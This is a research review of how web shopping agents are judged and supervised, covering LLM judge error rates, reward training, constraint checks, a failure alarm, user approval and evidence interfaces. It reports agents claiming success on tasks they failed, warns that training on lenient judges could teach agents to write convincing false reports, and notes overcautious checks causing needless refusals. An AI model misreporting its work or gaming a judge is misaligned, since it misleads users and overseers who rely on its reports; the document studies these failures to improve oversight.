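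*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that gather their own evidence by opening web pages, reading files or operating a restored copy of the software the agent had used. On 516 runs, gathering evidence raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64 to 77 out of 100 for a judge running on DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 59 to 72 for one running on GPT-5 mini.

On one group of search tasks, letting the DeepSeek judge open pages made it accept more claims, both true and false. Its false negative rate fell from 49% to 17%, but its false positive rate rose from 21% to 36%. In about 40% of its remaining errors on these tasks, it misread what it found, and in about 54% it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Shi and colleagues left out shopping tasks because prices and ratings change too quickly.

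These judges can also see only part of a page. Web pages are often long, so the judge receives a summary written by the same model, and the summary could leave out the row that reads "Water-repellent". Some of the study's instructions forbid the judge to add or infer anything beyond what it receives and tell it to reject any claim it can't verify. If the product page it receives stops above the specification table, a judge that follows these rules may reject a jacket that is waterproof, unless it opens the page again and finds the table.

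### How false positives distort a success rate

Suppose an agent buys a suitable jacket in a share *s* of its runs. The success rate that a judge reports is:

reported rate = *s* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *s*) × false positive rate

Take two agents that each make 100 attempts. The first succeeds 40 times and the second 60 times. Using the error rates measured on the 140 runs, the judges would report these success rates:

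| | First agent | Second agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 57% | 64% | 6 points |
| Universal Verifier | 28% | 41% | 13 points |

For the first agent, WebVoyager's judge passes about 30 of the 40 good purchases and 27 of the 60 bad ones. It overstates both agents' success rates, and it hides most of the difference between them because the weaker agent has more failures for the judge to pass by mistake. The Universal Verifier understates both rates but preserves more of the difference.

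In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, the Universal Verifier rescored runs that WebVoyager's judge had scored. Fara-7B's success rate fell from 75% to 38%, and that of an agent running on GPT-5 fell from 91% to 71%, so the gap between the two agents grew from 16 points to 33. The new rates are probably too low, since the verifier also rejects some successful runs.

Researchers could in principle calculate an agent's true success rate from its reported one, but only if they know the judge's error rates for that agent and those tasks. WebVoyager's judge had a false positive rate of 45% on one set of runs and 60% on the other. Correcting the first agent's reported 57% with the error rates from the second set gives an impossible success rate of about −9%. The error rates can also change when developers update an agent. A new version that writes more convincing reports could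 score higher without completing more tasks.

### When the judge also supplies the training reward

Developers also use judges to train agents. One method is to train the model to imitate only the runs that the judge passes. In the example above, WebVoyager's judge would pass 57 of the first agent's runs, but in 27 of those the agent bought an unsuitable jacket, so nearly half of the training examples would demonstrate a mistake. The Universal Verifier would pass about 28 runs, almost all of them good, and reject 13 other good ones.

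Lù and colleagues argue that an agent trained on such examples will learn to repeat the errors. They did not train one, so the size of the effect is unknown. It probably depends on which failed runs the judge passes. Random mistakes would mostly slow down learning. But if the judge tends to accept the final message as true, an agent gets the same reward for writing "the jacket is waterproof" whether or not it opened the specification table, and skipping the table takes fewer steps. Reinforcement learning could then make the agent better at writing convincing reports, raising its score without improving its purchases.

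False negatives also do harm, because they withhold the reward from runs in which the agent checked everything. But they mainly waste data, whereas a false positive teaches the agent to repeat a bad run. Avoiding false positives was a priority in developing the Universal Verifier for a similar reason. When an AI agent tried to improve the verifier, any change that raised its false positive rate was automatically undone, even if the verifier then agreed with people more often overall.

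## Methods that reduce these errors, and what they cost

A remedy can work before the agent chooses a product, just before it buys, during the run, at the payment page, or after it reports. The table shows what each remedy could do about the three possible causes of the bad jacket purchase.

| Remedy | Fact cut from the view | Fact never opened | Fact misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller pages, or marked cuts | supplies the text, or shows that some is missing | no effect | little effect |
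| Prompts or training to explore | no effect | main target | little effect |
| More steps | helps only if the agent can request the text | helps if the agent uses them to look | a chance to reread |
| Check of each constraint before buying | reveals the gap but can't fill it | sends the agent to look | helps only if the second reading differs |
| Alarm for failing runs | only if the agent visibly struggles | only if the agent visibly struggles | only if the agent visibly struggles |
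| User's approval | helps if the user looks at the page | helps if the user looks at the page | helps if the request quotes the line |
| Links to evidence afterwards | the user sees the full page | the missing page is noticeable | the user can read the line |

### Before deciding: exploring and keeping a record

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to look around before it buys, but this does little on its own. *Clearing the Fog* compared several prompts for GPT-4o in WebShop, which scores each purchase from 0 to 1:

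| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 |
| With an instruction to explore | 0.59 |
| History as a list, without notes | 0.65 |
| History as a list, with notes | 0.66 |
| History as a tree, without notes | 0.67 |
| History as a tree, with notes | 0.71 |

Most of the gain came from organising the agent's history as a tree. An ordinary history lists every action and page in one sequence, so a jacket the agent has rejected can look much like one it is still considering. In the tree, each action has its own entry, and the model can attach a note such as "navy, M, but only water-repellent". If a jacket proves unsuitable, the agent returns to an earlier entry and starts a new branch, keeping the old branch and its note.

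The researchers trained a small model to explore in two stages. First, they trained it to copy GPT-4o's exploring runs. It then scored 0.63, about the same as a model trained on the older demonstrations, which hardly ever go back. In the second stage, they compared the small model's next action with GPT-4o's at the same point in a run. They had a model finish the run several times from each action, and trained the small model to prefer the action with the higher average result. This raised the score to 0.72.

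The exploring agent made fully correct purchases in 88 of 198 tasks, only slightly more than an older agent's 80. Its perfect runs averaged 4.7 actions, while its runs that scored below 0.5 averaged 7.1. Long exploration is therefore often a sign that a task is going badly, so forcing an agent to explore more would not necessarily help.

A larger budget of steps lets an agent look further. In one run by Shen and colleagues, an agent had to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. The agent couldn't close a pop-up on the first recipe, and the second gave no temperature, so it went back to the list and found another that met all the conditions. Earlier in training, when it had fewer steps, it tended to keep retrying the first recipe.

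Shen and colleagues also compared trained and untrained models on WebArena's shopping tasks. The untrained model completed 27% of them. Training with a fixed limit of 30 steps gave 26%, a fixed limit of 10 gave 28%, and a limit that rose from 10 to 30 gave 34%. On Amazon, however, the rising limit did worse than the fixed limit of 10, so its value for shopping is uncertain.

One method that needs no training is to ask the agent to reconsider when it reports that it has finished. In the experiment described earlier, this made the agent change its next action about a quarter of the time. Its success rate rose on most of the test sites but fell on the map site.

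Letting an agent explore more or take more steps does not restore text that a program has removed from the page. If the program always cuts the page off before the specification table, the agent could open every jacket's page in the shop without learning which jackets are waterproof.

### Before buying: checking each constraint

An agent can also check its evidence immediately before the purchase. The following procedure is an illustration:

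1. List every condition in the user's request, without adding any.
2. Next to each condition, copy a line from a page that bears on it. For size and colour, the line must show the current selection. The price must be the one displayed after the last selection.
3. Mark each condition "met", "not met" or "unknown". If no line settles the matter, the answer is "unknown".
4. If an option is wrong, change it and return to step 2. If an attribute or the final price is wrong, go to another jacket.
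5. If a condition is unknown, take an action that could settle it, such as opening a tab or requesting missing text, and return to step 2.
6. Buy if every condition is met. If one is still unknown and no action can settle it, try another jacket or ask the user.

Suppose the agent is about to buy the $74 jacket whose long product page the program cuts at 6,000 characters, this time with a notice:

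| Condition | Evidence at first | First result | After requesting the missing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | "ready for wet weather" | unknown | not met: "Water-repellent" |
| Hooded | the description mentions a hood | met | met |
| Size M | the "M" button is selected | met | met |
| Navy | the "Navy" button is selected | met | met |
| Under $80 | $74, with M and navy selected | met | met |

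The agent rejects the jacket. If the program had cut the text without marking the cut, the agent would not have known whether the jacket was waterproof, and it would have moved on or asked the user. The check can't recover the missing row, but it can stop the agent from assuming the jacket is waterproof.

It offers less protection against misreading. An agent that thinks "ready for wet weather" means waterproof, or confuses "Water-repellent" with "waterproof", will still mark the condition as met. But if the agent copies the line, another model or the user can notice the mistake.

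This caution causes needless refusals. If the page for a waterproof jacket is cut in the same way without notice, the agent will pass over the jacket. If the shop has no other suitable jacket, the user gets nothing.

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested a related check that looks for evidence against an action instead of evidence for it. In the paper's example, an agent has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It can confirm the amount and the guest list on the invitation, yet still charge someone who had cancelled by message.

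Their method applies whenever an agent proposes an action that would change something:

- **Expect:** the model states what the action should achieve.
- **Suspect:** it lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before it gathers any new evidence.
- **Test:** it looks for evidence on each doubt without changing anything, and marks the doubt as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.

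If the agent confirms even one doubt about an action, it drafts a different action instead. It defers doubts that the available evidence can't settle, and these don't block the action. Deferral suits doubts that only the action can resolve, such as whether the network will fail, but it is riskier for the jacket purchase. If the specification table is missing and the agent defers its doubt about whether the jacket is waterproof, it buys the jacket anyway, whereas the illustrative check would stop the purchase.

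On 500 WebShop tasks, the method raised fully correct purchases from 38% to 51% with the model Qwen3.5-27B. Part of the gain may come from explanations of how the shop works, which appear in the prompts for the suspect and test steps but not in the agent's ordinary prompt. The evaluation also avoided some difficulties of a real website, because the agent used software commands instead of a browser, and one command returned the options selected so far. Every run had to end with a purchase, so the evaluation can't show whether the method would lead an agent to needlessly refuse to buy.

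Oh and colleagues examined why the method works in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated applications. They varied the question the model asked and whether it wrote its doubts or conditions down before testing them. These are the completion rates on the harder tasks, in per cent:

| Question | Written down first | Formed during the test |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6 | 72.7 |
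| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for errors helped only when the model first wrote down its doubts. Doing so also improved results with a plain checklist of conditions, but by less. When checking a jacket, the model could similarly write down, for each condition, what on the page would show that it was not met.

With the check, the agent completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks on three of the four models in AppWorld, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The check blocked 54% of the actions it reviewed. The agent redrafted a blocked action up to three times, after which the program ran the last version even if the check still objected. The check was more selective about the action that ended a task, blocking 21% of these in failed tasks and 2.9% in successful ones.

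The most common remaining error was failing to make a required change. A check on individual actions is poorly suited to catching this, because there is no wrong action to block. If an agent never clicks "Navy", only a check of the whole request before the agent presses Buy will find the omission.

### While the agent runs: an alarm for failing runs

A separate program can monitor a run for signs that it is going wrong. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built such a program and tested it on 361 desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and changing system settings. The agent failed 71 of these tasks. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed tasks and did not declare failure in any of the 71.

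The alarm needs no further calls to a language model. At each step it calculates a score *S* from signs such as phrases like "not working", unusually long output, and screens that the agent has seen before. A higher score means that the step looks less like those in successful runs. The alarm keeps a running total *W*:

W_now = max(0, W_before + S − 0.5)

The total falls back towards zero during normal steps and grows during a run of abnormal ones. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set this threshold using successful runs, to limit false alarms. At a threshold of about 17, the alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and sounded in 6.6% of successful runs. An alarm based only on the amount of text the agent had produced caught 34% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate.

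The early jacket purchase is close to the worst case for this method. If the agent buys after four actions, its score has to average about 4.7 per step to set off the alarm. An agent that confidently opens one jacket and presses Buy gives few signs of trouble. In the tests, the alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications but only 22% in browser tasks. It missed most failures that ended quickly and without obvious signs of trouble. It also can't detect a false belief, such as that water-repellent means waterproof, if the agent acts on it smoothly.

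An alarm's usefulness depends on the response to it. Stopping the agent whenever the alarm sounded cut the text the model produced by 28% but lowered full success from 80% to 72%. Calling in a stronger model to correct the agent worked better. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, the alarm sounded in 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Kumar and colleagues say that ordinary variation between runs could explain 13 such changes, so the help may account for only some of the 23. False alarms also did harm. When the researchers used a more sensitive threshold and reran 46 successful tasks that had triggered it, eight failed.

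The agent also checked separately for impossible tasks before changing anything. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. A shopping agent could make a similar check, but it would usually have to search the shop before it could tell that no suitable jacket existed.

### At the purchase: asking the user

Some agents stop before they pay. In one WebStep task, Fara had to book the cheapest Seattle condo with a pool, for three guests from April 14 to 17. It found the right property and reached the page with the "Confirm and pay" button. It then declared that it was done, as its developers had trained it to do before payment.

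Ordinary scoring counts this run as a failure because the site recorded no booking, but Chung and colleagues' more lenient rule counts it as a success. For a user, it is a success only if the agent makes clear that the booking still needs payment. A benchmark that counts it as a failure penalises the agent for leaving the decision to the user.

An agent that stops at the payment page gives the user a chance to catch only some errors. The order summary for a jacket would normally show the size, colour and price, so a careful user could notice that the size is L instead of M. The summary probably wouldn't show whether the jacket is waterproof. When the agent asks for approval, it should therefore show its evidence for that condition or say that it found none.

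Whether to ask at all depends on the cost of a mistake and of an interruption. Suppose the right jacket is worth $10 to the user beyond its price, a wrong one again costs $20, and answering a question takes $1 worth of time. Let *p* be the chance that an unconfirmed jacket is waterproof. If the user always finds the correct answer when asked, the expected values are:

- Buy without asking: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*)
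- Ask first: 10*p* − 1
- Skip the jacket: 0

The agent should skip the jacket when *p* is below 10%, ask when it is between 10% and 95%, and buy without asking when it is above 95%. At 50%, asking gains $4 on average, whereas buying without asking loses $5.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studied when shopping agents should buy without asking. Models often bought when people would have wanted to be asked first. A light check of whether the evidence justified the purchase reduced this problem, with far fewer interruptions than asking about every purchase. People also differed in when they wanted to be asked, and a few examples of a person's own decisions predicted this better than any prompt or choice of model tested.

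If the agent asks only at the end of a long task, an early mistake can also force the user to start again. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models the time a user spends confirming a step, finding an error, correcting it and redoing the work, and uses this to choose when the agent should pause. In a study with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 14% less time. For the jacket, it might be useful for the agent to pause after choosing a product but before entering an address.

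When requests are frequent, people start to approve them without reading, which is called *approval fatigue*. The evidence comes mostly from agents that handle files or other software, where requests can be far more frequent than purchases. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that, of 16 people asked about their habits, only three read such requests carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

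*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the approval request did not give the user enough information. Some users had turned approval requests off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

Fatigue can lead users to approve requests without reading them, which greatly reduces the value of asking. If only three users in 16 read the request about the jacket and the rest approve it blindly, asking at *p* = 50% loses about $4 instead of gaining $4. That is almost as bad as buying without asking, and worse than skipping the jacket. Shoppers may well read more carefully when their own money is at stake.

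A user can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some systems already do this, but that the requests people see most often contain the least information. Approving a plan in advance wouldn't protect the jacket's buyer, because "Find a waterproof navy jacket in M and buy it" is a good plan and the agent makes its mistake while carrying it out.

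### Afterwards: evidence the user can open

A user can check a finished task by reading the agent's log, but most of the log is irrelevant. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs on live websites and found that only a quarter of the steps contained evidence needed to check the answer. Ordinary source links give the user less to read, but they may open a page without the filters or sort order that the agent used.

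The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the pages the answer depends on. It then opens these pages live, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the relevant parts in red. The user can click and type in the pages. In one case, an agent had looked for student apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user could change the location directly on the page and keep the student filter and the sorting by price.

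A live page can also show the user what the agent missed. Even if the program had cut the jacket's specification table from the agent's text, the user could scroll down and read it. If the agent never opened the product page, that page would be missing from the evidence, which would be a warning. But HANSEL found only 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, and only 80% of the pages it selected were on their list. It occasionally presented the model's own reasoning as page content. A live page may also have changed since the agent saw it.

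Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 14 people, who each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and the agent's response with source links for the other four. They had access to the full log in both cases.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the user's final answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
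| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

HANSEL clearly saves time, but the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, users gave the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL, compared with 17 of 28 with source links. HANSEL users still gave a wrong answer in about a third of these cases, even though they had the evidence in front of them, no distractions and instructions to get it right.

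Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem with another interface for checking agents' work. The interface saved time, but users' confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer.

Checking afterwards is also too late to prevent a purchase. If the agent stops at the payment page, as Fara did, the user could open the same evidence before paying. The check would take 130 seconds, but a user who found "Water-repellent" in the specification table would not have to return the jacket.
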